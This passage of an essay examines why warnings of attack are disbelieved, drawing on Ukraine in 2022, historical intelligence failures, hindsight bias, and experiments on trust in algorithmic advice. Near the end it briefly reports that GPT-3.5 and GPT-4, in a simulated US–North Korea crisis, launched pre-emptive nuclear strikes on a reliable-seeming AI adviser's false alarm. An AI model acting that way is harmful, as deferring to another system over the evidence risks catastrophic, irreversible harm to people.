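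Iraq probably mattered mostly because it gave people who already thought an invasion absurd a reason to discount the new evidence. The comparison also had an obvious weakness, since in 2003 the American government was using intelligence to justify a war it wanted to fight, but in 2022 it had ruled out fighting Russia over Ukraine. It might still have exaggerated the danger to unite NATO, but it had much less to gain than in 2003.

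### Publishing intelligence to persuade

The Biden administration published intelligence to expose Russian pretexts for war and to unite and reassure its allies. Policy officials proposed what to release, and intelligence officers decided what they could declassify without revealing how they had obtained it.

This protected the sources but left out most of the evidence about Putin's intentions. Journalists and the public could use commercial satellite images to confirm that Russian troops were near the border, which few people doubted, but not to check whether Putin meant to use those troops. On 3 February, for example, American officials described the planned atrocity film in detail, including actors playing mourners and staged Ukrainian equipment, but did not release their evidence for the claim.

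Publishing a correct warning could also make it look false. If Russia dropped a fake attack because the Americans had exposed it, sceptics would see only that the predicted attack never happened. Predicting dates caused a similar problem. On 10 February American intelligence pointed to an attack around the 16th or 17th, and later to one around the 22nd. These estimates were only days out, but each date that passed without an attack gave doubters another reason to think they were right, as missed dates had in 1941.

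The disclosures did not prevent the invasion, but Blinken believed that they had delayed it. He may be right, though he had an interest in thinking so, and no Russian evidence confirms it.

Private briefings had a more definite effect. After about a month of them, the unconvinced NATO allies had not changed their opinion of Putin, but they agreed to start planning in case the Americans were right. They could see that planning for an invasion was worthwhile even if they didn't think one was likely.

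### Why the Americans expected Kyiv to fall

American officials correctly predicted the attack but misjudged its result. Biden's advisers had told him that Russian forces would take Kyiv within a few days, and the secretary of Ukraine's security council, Oleksiy Danilov, recalled hearing that the country would last four or five days. Russia never captured the city, and by April it had withdrawn its troops from the area.

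General Scott Berrier, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment". But Burns said that American analysts had never doubted that Ukrainians would defend their country. Both could be right if the analysts expected determined resistance but thought Russia was strong enough to overcome it quickly.

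The two predictions depended on different kinds of evidence. Spies and intercepted messages can reveal an attacker's plan, but not how well either army will fight. Recipients should not doubt what a source says about the plan because its forecast of the battle is bad, or automatically trust the forecast because they trust the source about the plan.

The American error may even have made the correct warning easier to believe, because an invasion that would succeed in days seemed more worthwhile for Putin. The French judged the costs soundly, which made them doubt that he would attack. But the difference was not always so clear, because Driedger and Polianskii found that the forecasters they surveyed did not expect Ukraine to stop an advance on Kyiv either. Those forecasters mostly expected Russia to suffer afterwards, from the occupation and sanctions.

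Pessimism about Ukraine also made the warning less useful. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* argues that this pessimism limited military aid before the invasion, because some experts thought a war would end too quickly for weapons to help. If so, the pessimism may also have made the warning less convincing to Zelensky, who took the lack of advanced weapons as a sign that the danger was not urgent.

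### What belief would have changed

Ukraine had the most to gain from believing the warning fully. Its commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster, but political leaders held him back. Early in the invasion, Russian forces outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by about 12 to 1. If leaders had accepted that the capital was a main target, they could have moved more troops there and blocked the roads from Belarus. This would have cost less and caused less alarm than a general mobilisation, though it might have weakened the defence in the east.

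The effect of earlier belief is less certain for Germany. Before the invasion, it prepared sanctions but offered Ukraine only 5,000 helmets, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz ruled out lethal weapons. Two days after the invasion, his government agreed to send some. The reversal suggests that Germany might have sent aid sooner if it had believed Russia would invade. But a senior official told Sweijs and colleagues that sending military help was "not in our DNA", and it may have taken the shock of a real invasion to change that.

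Belief did not guarantee action in Washington either. In an essay for The Cipher Brief, a former American intelligence officer complains that governments imposed the strongest sanctions, and greatly increased weapons deliveries, only after Russia attacked. He blames incentives, since an official who acts on a false alarm faces visible consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true warning is spread among many people. This is plausible, but there was also a strategic argument for delaying sanctions. Once the West had imposed them, it could no longer threaten them to deter Putin. That argument does not explain the delay in sending weapons.

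Governments and companies made useful preparations while the public argument continued. The essay's author led a corporate intelligence team that predicted the invasion to within a day, and the company moved its staff to safety in time. In December the United States sent specialists to Kyiv to find Russian malware in transport and military networks, and in January it approved a secure line between Ukraine's armed forces and the American headquarters in Germany. Britain delivered anti-tank missiles. In early February Biden ordered about 2,000 troops to Germany and Poland and moved another 1,000 to Romania.

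Ukraine's intelligence services made contingency plans and held an exercise even though they were still somewhat sceptical. The government called up reservists and declared a state of emergency only in the last two days before the attack. Shortly before it began, the armed forces moved many of their aircraft and air-defence units away from their usual positions, and Russia's opening strikes failed to destroy either the air force or the air defences.

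## What the historical cases can and cannot prove

The failures from Barbarossa to Ukraine cannot by themselves show that leaders generally tend to disbelieve warnings. They are famous because someone dismissed a warning and the event followed. A historian who chooses cases for that reason will find disbelief in all of them, even if it is rare overall.

### The false warnings that people rightly dismissed

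Suppose two ministers each receive 100 warnings during their careers, of which 10 are true and 90 are false.

| | True warnings dismissed | False warnings dismissed | Share of believed warnings that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minister A** | 8 of 10 | 89 of 90 | 2 of 3 |
| **Minister B** | 8 of 10 | 72 of 90 | 2 of 20 |

Minister A was 18 times as likely to believe a true warning as a false one, while Minister B was equally likely to believe either, which is no better than chance. A historian who studied only the true warnings would miss this difference and judge the ministers equally bad, because each career contained eight disasters. Minister A may still have been too sceptical if missing an attack was much worse than responding to a false alarm, but the historian could not determine this from the eight disasters alone.

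In a note to his article on intelligence failure, the political scientist Richard Betts repeats a story that illustrates how histories can leave out false warnings (Betts 1978, *Analysis, War, and Decision*). A researcher at the British Foreign Office supposedly retired in 1950 after 47 years in which worried colleagues kept predicting war. He said he had denied it each time and "was only wrong twice". A history of his two mistakes would omit about 45 years of correct answers. But he presumably failed to foresee the world wars, so being right 96% of the time was not much of an achievement.

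Actual counts of false warnings are rare. An unusually good one covers the 147 American missile-warning conferences of 1979 and 1980, but none of the threats they assessed was real, so nobody can tell from the count how the officers would have treated a true warning.

False warnings also matter in judging Israel's failure in 1973. Betts notes that Israeli commanders thought an attack was more likely in May than they did in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with his colleagues because he had challenged the intelligence officers. Any assessment of those officers' judgment should credit them for being right in May.

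Any count of false warnings may also include some true ones that led the attacker to cancel.

Nobody seems to know how often warnings succeed. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, writes that there have been dozens of failures like Pearl Harbor for every success like the American warning about Ukraine. The US Army War College's War Room, introducing an interview with Betts, says that successes, such as thwarted attacks, are "far more numerous" than failures. Neither gives a count, and they may be referring to different kinds of attack. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, reviewed the research on warning and found mostly studies of single failures, with very little detailed work on successes.

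### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Historians also know how each case ended, which can make the warnings look stronger than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this effect, now called hindsight bias, in three experiments published in 1975 (reprinted as Fischhoff 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*).

In the first experiment, students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the account. Others also read a sentence stating which of four possible outcomes had occurred, although for most of these groups the sentence was false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

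In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. In one comparison, students who did not know the result gave the British a 34% chance of victory, and those who read that the British had won gave them 57%.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Reading about an outcome still raised their estimates of its likelihood by an average of 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered, and the increase was 8.7 points. A historian judging an officer like Kermit Tyler at Pearl Harbor has much the same task as the students in the third experiment.

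Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One fact was that British officers learned caution after early defeats. Students who read that Britain had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while students who did not know the result rated it at 4.3. Similarly, a report of bridging equipment opposite the Ardennes looks more important to someone who knows that German tanks later attacked there.

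Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a 2021 study of 890 people that found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failed replications, which may be reports of the same study. One of them, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with an overall effect of 0.12 standard deviations.

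Hindsight bias as large as Fischhoff found would not excuse most of the failures. Learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds his students gave it, and in the most extreme comparison multiplied them by 3.5. Suppose a historian now thinks the evidence in June 1941 made a German attack 80% likely. Dividing those odds by 3.5 reduces the probability to about 53%, still far more than Stalin needed to justify hiding his aircraft. But the effect was largest for outcomes that had seemed least likely, and a famous disaster may distort judgment more than a short text about an obscure war.

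### Wohlstetter on noise and Betts on inevitable failure

Fischhoff wrote in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Roberta Wohlstetter's book *Pearl Harbor* (1962) had strongly influenced his research. Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argued that the United States had plenty of signs of the attack, but they were scattered among agencies and buried in noise, meaning signs that pointed elsewhere. Bureaucracy delayed some of the warning signs, and secrecy rules kept others from the people who needed them. She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, but beforehand it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

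Some of the noise consisted of true warnings about other targets. Copple notes that Navy analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack Malaya, which it did within hours of attacking Pearl Harbor. This expectation may have made an attack on Hawaii seem less likely.

Wohlstetter's argument is a good defence of officers who had only fragments of the evidence, but a weaker one of NASA's managers, who heard the engineers' whole case against launching Challenger in one evening. The foreword to her book also blames "a poverty of expectations", a habit of worrying about familiar dangers instead of likely ones. This habit is closer to disbelief, because someone who has hardly considered an attack will underestimate its likelihood and then need too much evidence to believe a warning.

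Betts argued in 1978 that no reorganisation could prevent such failures, because evidence is ambiguous, people are torn between interpretations, and reforms introduced after one disaster decay before the next. Remedies such as appointing a devil's advocate create problems of their own. He blamed leaders more than analysts for the major failures, because leaders "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, finds a paradox in Betts's work: accurate signals always precede a major failure, yet failures are inevitable.

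The two claims are compatible, because the second is about warnings in general, and someone may still be to blame for a particular failure. Some of the dismissed warnings were specific and came from good sources. The Dutch resistance named the places near Arnhem where German troops were, and the director of the CIA told President Zelensky which airport Russia planned to seize. Ambiguity is a poor excuse for dismissing warnings like these. But precise details alone do not make a warning reliable. Stalin was given fourteen invasion dates that passed without an attack.

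### Outcomes between success and failure

Calling each case a success or a failure hides where the process broke down. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes grading three things separately: how well analysts understood the threat, how well the warning reached decision-makers, and how receptive they were. Each gets one of five grades, from full success to complete failure. Ikani applied the scheme to three surprises:

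| Case | Analysis | Communication | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, as the EU saw it | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |
| Covid-19 in the UK | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |

The Crimean case is closest to the failures of 1941 and 2022. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their EU colleagues about Russia, but officials dismissed the two ministers as hawks. In Britain, the problem began with the analysis. The government had prepared mainly for influenza, and its experts rated other new diseases as a smaller danger, so even a more trusting prime minister would have had a poor plan.

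The scheme helps separate disbelieved warnings from those that never arrived, but it does not isolate disbelief completely. In September 2015 an FBI agent telephoned the Democratic National Committee about Russian hackers and reached a general help desk. An employee who later spoke to the agent wrote only a mild memo, mainly because the employee doubted that the agent was really from the FBI. Ikani counts this disbelief under communication. The grades for reception also combine leaders who did not believe a warning with leaders who believed it but could not agree on a response. Ikani chose three events that took governments by surprise, so the scheme does not correct for selection either.

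Copple concludes from Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War that armed forces should plan to act on ambiguous warnings, because an unambiguous one may never come. At one planning session Copple attended, American officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what an unambiguous warning would be without agreeing.

The advice is sound for precautions with few downsides, and Israel's reliance on 48 hours' notice is a good example of the danger. But two failures can't show how low the threshold should be, because they don't show the downsides of responding to ambiguous warnings that turn out to be false. Proctor finds disagreement about how serious those downsides are. One writer thinks people forgive a false alarm much more easily than a missed attack, while others warn that repeated false alarms weaken the response to the next one.

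### A warning that commanders believed: Midway, 1942

Six months after Pearl Harbor, the US Navy believed a true warning and won a major battle because of it. Its codebreakers in Hawaii, under Commander Joseph Rochefort, could read only a small part of the messages in Japan's main naval code. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) explains that the codebreakers reconstructed the Japanese grid map of the Pacific and concluded that "AF", the target of a coming operation, was the American base at Midway.

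They then tested this conclusion. The base at Midway broadcast an uncoded message saying its water plant had broken down, and the codebreakers soon read a Japanese report that AF was short of fresh water. That report would have been very unlikely if AF had been anywhere else. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had three aircraft carriers waiting near Midway when the Japanese arrived in June. His forces sank four Japanese carriers and lost one of their own.

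Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compared Midway with Pearl Harbor in a book on surprise attacks. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Dahl thinks preventing an attack takes both precise tactical intelligence and decision-makers who are receptive to it. According to a second review, from Air University, he thinks the decision-makers made the main difference, because information was available in both cases. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) likewise stresses that an intelligence officer convinced Nimitz that his analysis was trustworthy.

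Nimitz deserves credit, but he had much better evidence than the commanders in Hawaii had in 1941, when no decrypted order had named Pearl Harbor as a target. The codebreakers had also just proved their worth. Safford (2020) notes in *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway*, written in 1944, that their work had brought about the Battle of the Coral Sea in May. And the country was already at war, so another Japanese attack was likely and Nimitz had no peacetime routine to protect. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much receptiveness mattered, and Nimitz may have been receptive partly because the evidence was good.

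### Instruments, analysts and agents

The cases are even less informative about distrust of machines. This table sorts them by the main source of the dismissed warning. "Analysts" includes engineers and scientists, and "agents" includes other informants.

| Case | Main source | What the recipients doubted |
|---|---|---|
| Opana, 1941 | Instrument | Whether the aircraft were hostile |
| Soviet Union, 1941 | Agents | Germany's intentions and the agents' honesty |
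| Arnhem, 1944 | Agents and analysts | Whether the SS divisions could fight effectively |
| Ardennes, 1944 | Analysts | Whether and where Germany would attack |
| Israel, 1973 | Agents and analysts | Egypt's intentions |
| Challenger, 1986 | Analysts | Whether cold would stop the seals working |
| Fukushima, 2008 | Analysts | Whether the forecast was reliable |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Analysts | Russia's intentions |
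| Israel, 2023 | Analysts | Hamas's abilities and intentions |

Opana is the only clear case of someone dismissing a sensor's warning, and even there Tyler accepted that the radar had detected aircraft. Cameras and satellites supplied some of the evidence in other cases. Recipients usually accepted what the pictures showed but disputed what it meant, more because the conclusion was unwelcome than because they distrusted the technology.

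Fukushima is perhaps the closest case to leaders dismissing an algorithm, because the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate came from a computer calculation. But Sakae Muto, the executive who asked for more study, had doubts about the human-made earthquake forecast behind the calculation. In three other cases, the mistake involved trusting technology too much: decrypted messages in the Ardennes, listening devices in 1973 and the Gaza border barrier in 2023.

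Officers have also rejected alarms from nuclear warning systems, but those systems have only ever given false alarms. Unlike the radar at Opana, an AI system might also report that an enemy was about to attack, which is the kind of claim about intentions that Stalin and the Israeli analysts resisted. The cases give some reason to expect resistance to such a claim, but not to expect more resistance because it came from a machine.

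### Mistakes that did not depend on the outcome

Some of the errors remain errors even after allowing for selection and hindsight. Tyler failed to telephone, Stalin delayed hiding his aircraft, the Israeli intelligence chief gave a false assurance about the listening devices, and Challenger was launched in the cold. Each of these would have been a mistake even if no disaster had followed.

By this standard, it is harder to call French and German doubts in November 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine a mistake, because the Americans were still withholding much of their evidence. By mid-February the case for precautions was much stronger, and it would have been even if Putin had not invaded.

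The clearer cases prove that experienced people sometimes dismiss good warnings for bad reasons, even when they have days or years to think. They do not show how often this happens, or whether it is more common than believing false alarms.

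## Experiments on distrust of algorithms

The historical cases do not show whether people resist a warning more when it comes from a machine, because in none of them did the same warning come from both a machine and a person. Experimenters can test this by giving two groups identical advice and telling one group that it came from software and the other that it came from a human analyst. They can also decide in advance whether the advice is right, so hindsight does not affect who counts as mistaken.

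Few of the experiments include both a human adviser for comparison and questions with right answers. Without the human adviser, researchers can't tell whether a participant who ignores the software would ignore anyone's advice. They also can't tell whether ignoring the advice was a mistake unless the questions have right answers.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have had evidence since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas often predict better than experts, but people make little use of them. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) credits the term "algorithm aversion" to Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who published a series of experiments in 2015.

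In some experiments, people used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's. Those who had first seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* suggests that people may expect too much of an algorithm at first, and may then doubt that it can learn from its errors. That doubt is often justified for a fixed formula, but it is a poor reason to prefer a human who is less accurate now.

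In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency. They asked people for estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that people can show this "algorithm appreciation" even when they know little or nothing about how the algorithm works.

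The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail, and many of Dietvorst's participants were also willing to choose the model before they had seen it perform. Logg and her colleagues found that people favored the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's. Experienced forecasters, including national security professionals, relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result.

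### Measuring how far people follow advice

Logg's team used a standard measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an analyst thinks there are 200 tanks in a forest, software estimates 300, and the analyst changes the estimate to 240. The weight of advice is the change of 40 divided by the original gap of 100, or 0.4. An analyst who ignored the software would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1. If the software had also estimated 200, the formula would have divided by zero, and researchers could not have told whether the analyst was willing to follow its advice.

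People also give too little weight to advice from other people. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their judgements 37% of the way towards the advice when they had no particular information about the adviser's quality, 32% when the adviser seemed poor and 48% when the adviser seemed good.

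Two equally accurate people whose errors are independent should each move about 50% of the way toward the other's estimate. If the adviser's typical error is half the size of the recipient's, the best weight for the advice is 80%. By that standard, 48% is low for a good adviser. A low weight for an algorithm's advice is therefore evidence of distrust of algorithms only if people would have given the same advice more weight had it come from a human.

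### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually by converting them to a common scale such as Cohen's d. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If people rate AI half a standard deviation below humans, d is −0.50, and about 69% of ratings of humans are above the average rating of AI.

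*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the decision did not need to consider an individual's circumstances. Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales and dating a painting.

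Missile detection seems to be a similar task, since nobody needs a radar reading tailored to them. On this theory, officers would welcome a system's reading if they thought it better than a person's. They might still reject its judgment of an enemy leader's intentions if they thought humans were better at judging them.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a second meta-analysis, examined 440 results from 76,142 consumers and found a weaker overall preference for humans, with an average d of −0.21. The preference had shrunk almost to nothing in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic studies. It was larger for transport and public safety than for business, which is a reason not to assume it has also disappeared from military work.

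Only 67 of those 440 results measured what people did. Most of the others measured opinions or intentions. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that appreciation was stronger in measures of attitude than of behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis, which separated bystanders evaluating advice from people who had to decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions. An official's praise for a warning system at a demonstration may therefore poorly predict whether the official would act on its alarm.

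All of these averages also depend on how good people thought the AI was. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), which drew on data from more than 119,000 people, likewise found that an AI's capability affected how readily people accepted it. Most of the studies are older than the AI models of 2026, so their averages may be weak evidence about trust in current systems.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

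In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, on a military task. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, some with an important feature hidden.

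After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The adviser was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their answer or switch.

People switched answers in 23% of rounds. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it should have matched people's first answer in about half the rounds, leaving no reason to switch. If nobody switched in those rounds, people switched in about 46% of the rounds where the advice contradicted them.

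Horowitz and Kahn expected that people who knew least about AI would avoid it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew most would trust it about the right amount. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most.

The paper concludes that people who know least about AI are slightly more averse to it. But the people who know most switched even less often, so by the same reasoning they were the most averse. The curve also doesn't show who trusted AI the right amount, because switching to a wrong answer counted the same as switching to a right one.

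Switching is also weak evidence of overtrust, because participants averaged only 2.65 right answers on five practice questions, barely better than guessing. Someone that bad at a task has good reason to defer to an adviser described as well trained. People who did better on the practice questions switched slightly less, as they should have. But describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, though that information should have been important.

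People showed no general preference for human advisers. They switched slightly more often for the human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. They reported that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%.

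The percentages seem to use the wrong denominators, so they may be weaker evidence than they appear that aversion is more common than automation bias. The paper says they are based on trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet its totals of 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians are about what one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice. If the totals do cover all those rounds, they combine trials with right and wrong advice and include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant.

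If the AI's advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, the 229 rejections of right advice that the paper counts would be 89% of those 258 trials. A rate that high makes sense only if many of the "rejections" came from cadets who had already given the right answer, got the same answer from the AI and kept it. These cadets had followed the advice but were counted as averse to it.

A rough correction can be made from the practice rounds, in which cadets were right 77% of the time. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate, correct advice agreed with them in about 199 trials and contradicted them in about 59. Subtracting the 199 agreements from the 229 rejections leaves about 30 real rejections, or about half of the 59 trials in which correct advice contradicted them. The same calculation for civilians, who were right 52% of the time in practice, gives a rejection rate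 of about 80%.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all counted trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Rejected right advice that contradicted them (rough estimate) | 50% | 80% |

The second row comes from the paper's regression, which adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores. The last row depends on practice scores from rounds with no time limit, so it could be quite inaccurate. If cadets were right only 70% of the time under time pressure, their figure would be about 62%. Even so, cadets may have been less likely than civilians to reject correct advice, although Kahn and colleagues report no difference. Settling this would require the trial-by-trial data.

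Both groups still often rejected correct advice, but not necessarily because they distrusted algorithms. They were about as reluctant to change their answers after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI. On the paper's measure of switching, cadets changed 6.5% of their answers after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, a difference that could easily be chance. For civilians, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, perhaps because they count trials differently. The paper acknowledges that its measure of switching cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

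Much of the stubbornness was also sensible. The AI was wrong as often as it was right, so a cadet who always followed it would have been right 50% of the time, compared with 77% in practice without help. Rejecting such poor advice is not algorithm aversion in the strict sense. However, the cadets could not know how poor it was, since some were told that the AI had been extensively tested. They reasonably switched their answers almost twice as often for advisers described as well tested as for those described as untested (8.5% against 4.6%).

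The cadets' answers to a questionnaire also suggest that doubts about AI need not lead people to reject its advice. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans overall, while more civilians agreed than disagreed. Yet the cadets treated human and AI advice alike. The paper proposes that they followed wrong advice less often than the civilians because of their training. That may be so, but there are other possible reasons, such as timing. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and the cadets took it three years later.

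### Israeli personnel and recommended strikes

A much larger military study did find a preference for human advice. *Black Box Warfare* (Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system for recommending targets. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to AI advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

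In an experiment described in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the target. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

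Unlike the aircraft task, this task does not seem to have had a correct answer. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a study of whether personnel defer more to AI or to human analysts, but neither it nor Shereshevsky mentions any target that participants should have approved or refused. The experiment therefore measured a preference and cannot show that the preference led to worse decisions. An officer may be right to hesitate before killing bystanders on an AI's recommendation.

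The lack of a correct answer also limits the finding about automation bias. The personnel trusted the system less than they trusted officers, but they could still have trusted both too much. Refusing to bomb someone also differs from refusing to believe that bombs are coming, because a person might want more proof before killing than before taking shelter.

Early press reports from Gaza suggested the opposite of distrust, with Israeli operators taking only seconds to approve targets that a system called Lavender had generated. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, a high approval rate could come from the army's rules rather than from operators' trust in the machine. An experiment that leaves each participant free to decide would not detect the effect of such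 rules.

The Australian Army Research Centre reports experiments on ethical decisions in battle, in which participants chose between options with or without information from an AI that interprets images. The AI made no detectable difference. The researchers thought this was because participants were confident in what they could see for themselves, and warned that such systems might still have an effect in a real battle.

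In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. The survey varied several features of an imaginary system at once to see which changed the officers' trust. They trusted it more if it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, left humans some control, or was under international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. It is good evidence about the officers' considered opinions, but they were not responding to possibly wrong advice under time pressure.

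Trained professionals have followed bad automated advice in such conditions. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight simulation of an engine fire in which some pilots had an automated checklist that gave wrong guidance. Of these pilots, 75% followed it, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same error. The pilots knew far more about engines than Horowitz and Kahn's participants knew about aircraft recognition, but their expertise did not keep most of those with the automated checklist from following its wrong guidance.

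### A simulated nuclear crisis

Only one of these experiments concerned nuclear weapons. In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, participants had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

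One group had no AI. The other two also saw a risk assessment that Tao had written but presented as an AI's analysis of the same 25 indicators. In one of these groups, the AI was reliable throughout the first four crises. In the other, it failed once, reporting a very high risk when the indicators showed a low one.

In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

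| Group | Launched a pre-emptive strike |
|---|---|
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

These percentages match 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. The group with the reliable AI therefore made about eight more launches than it would have at the rate of the group without AI. The result depends on those eight launches, which are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The result also fits earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite, in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

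Tao calls the increase automation bias, but no group had a human adviser. Tao acknowledges that a trusted human analyst who gave the same 67% might have persuaded just as many people. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and none faced the consequences of a real decision. Tao thinks real leaders could be less biased, because they would take more care, or more biased, because they would be under greater stress and might have relied on the system for years.

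Tao designed the final alarm as an error, so the experiment could measure only mistaken trust in a false alarm. It never tested a true AI alarm that the other evidence did not support. Such an alarm would have looked the same to participants, so they would presumably have responded the same way, with about 69% of the group with the reliable AI and about 91% of the group whose AI had failed declining to launch. Whether declining showed good judgment or wrongful distrust of a good AI depends on how often such alarms are true.

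Some of those who declined to launch may also have believed the AI, because people tended to launch only when they put the chance of attack above about 61%. The reliable AI's warning did raise participants' estimates of the risk. To measure disbelief, an experiment would also need to offer milder responses, such as dispersing bombers, and record who rejected even those.

Participants who had seen the AI fail once launched about as often as people with no AI, so a single failure seems to have removed its influence completely. This resembles the loss of trust that Dietvorst and his colleagues observed, but here it was more reasonable. The failure was a false alarm that the indicators did not support, and they did not support the test alarm either. Participants had seen the AI make this mistake in one of only four earlier crises. They would have had less reason to ignore the test alarm if the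 AI had instead missed an attack.

Tao also ran the survey on two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the final crisis. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. Newer models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a second AI would be an independent check on the first.

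### The USS Vincennes

Researchers know what the machine showed people in an experiment, but this can be much harder to establish for a real accident. Writers have used the Vincennes as an example of both too much and too little trust in a computer. In *Wired for War* (2009), P. W. Singer argued that the crew trusted their computer too much when it showed the Iranian airliner as an F-14 fighter. But Kahn and colleagues blame the crew for rejecting a correct identification.

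The US Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, does not fully support either version. It found that the ship's Aegis system worked as designed. The system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had to interpret its measurements themselves.

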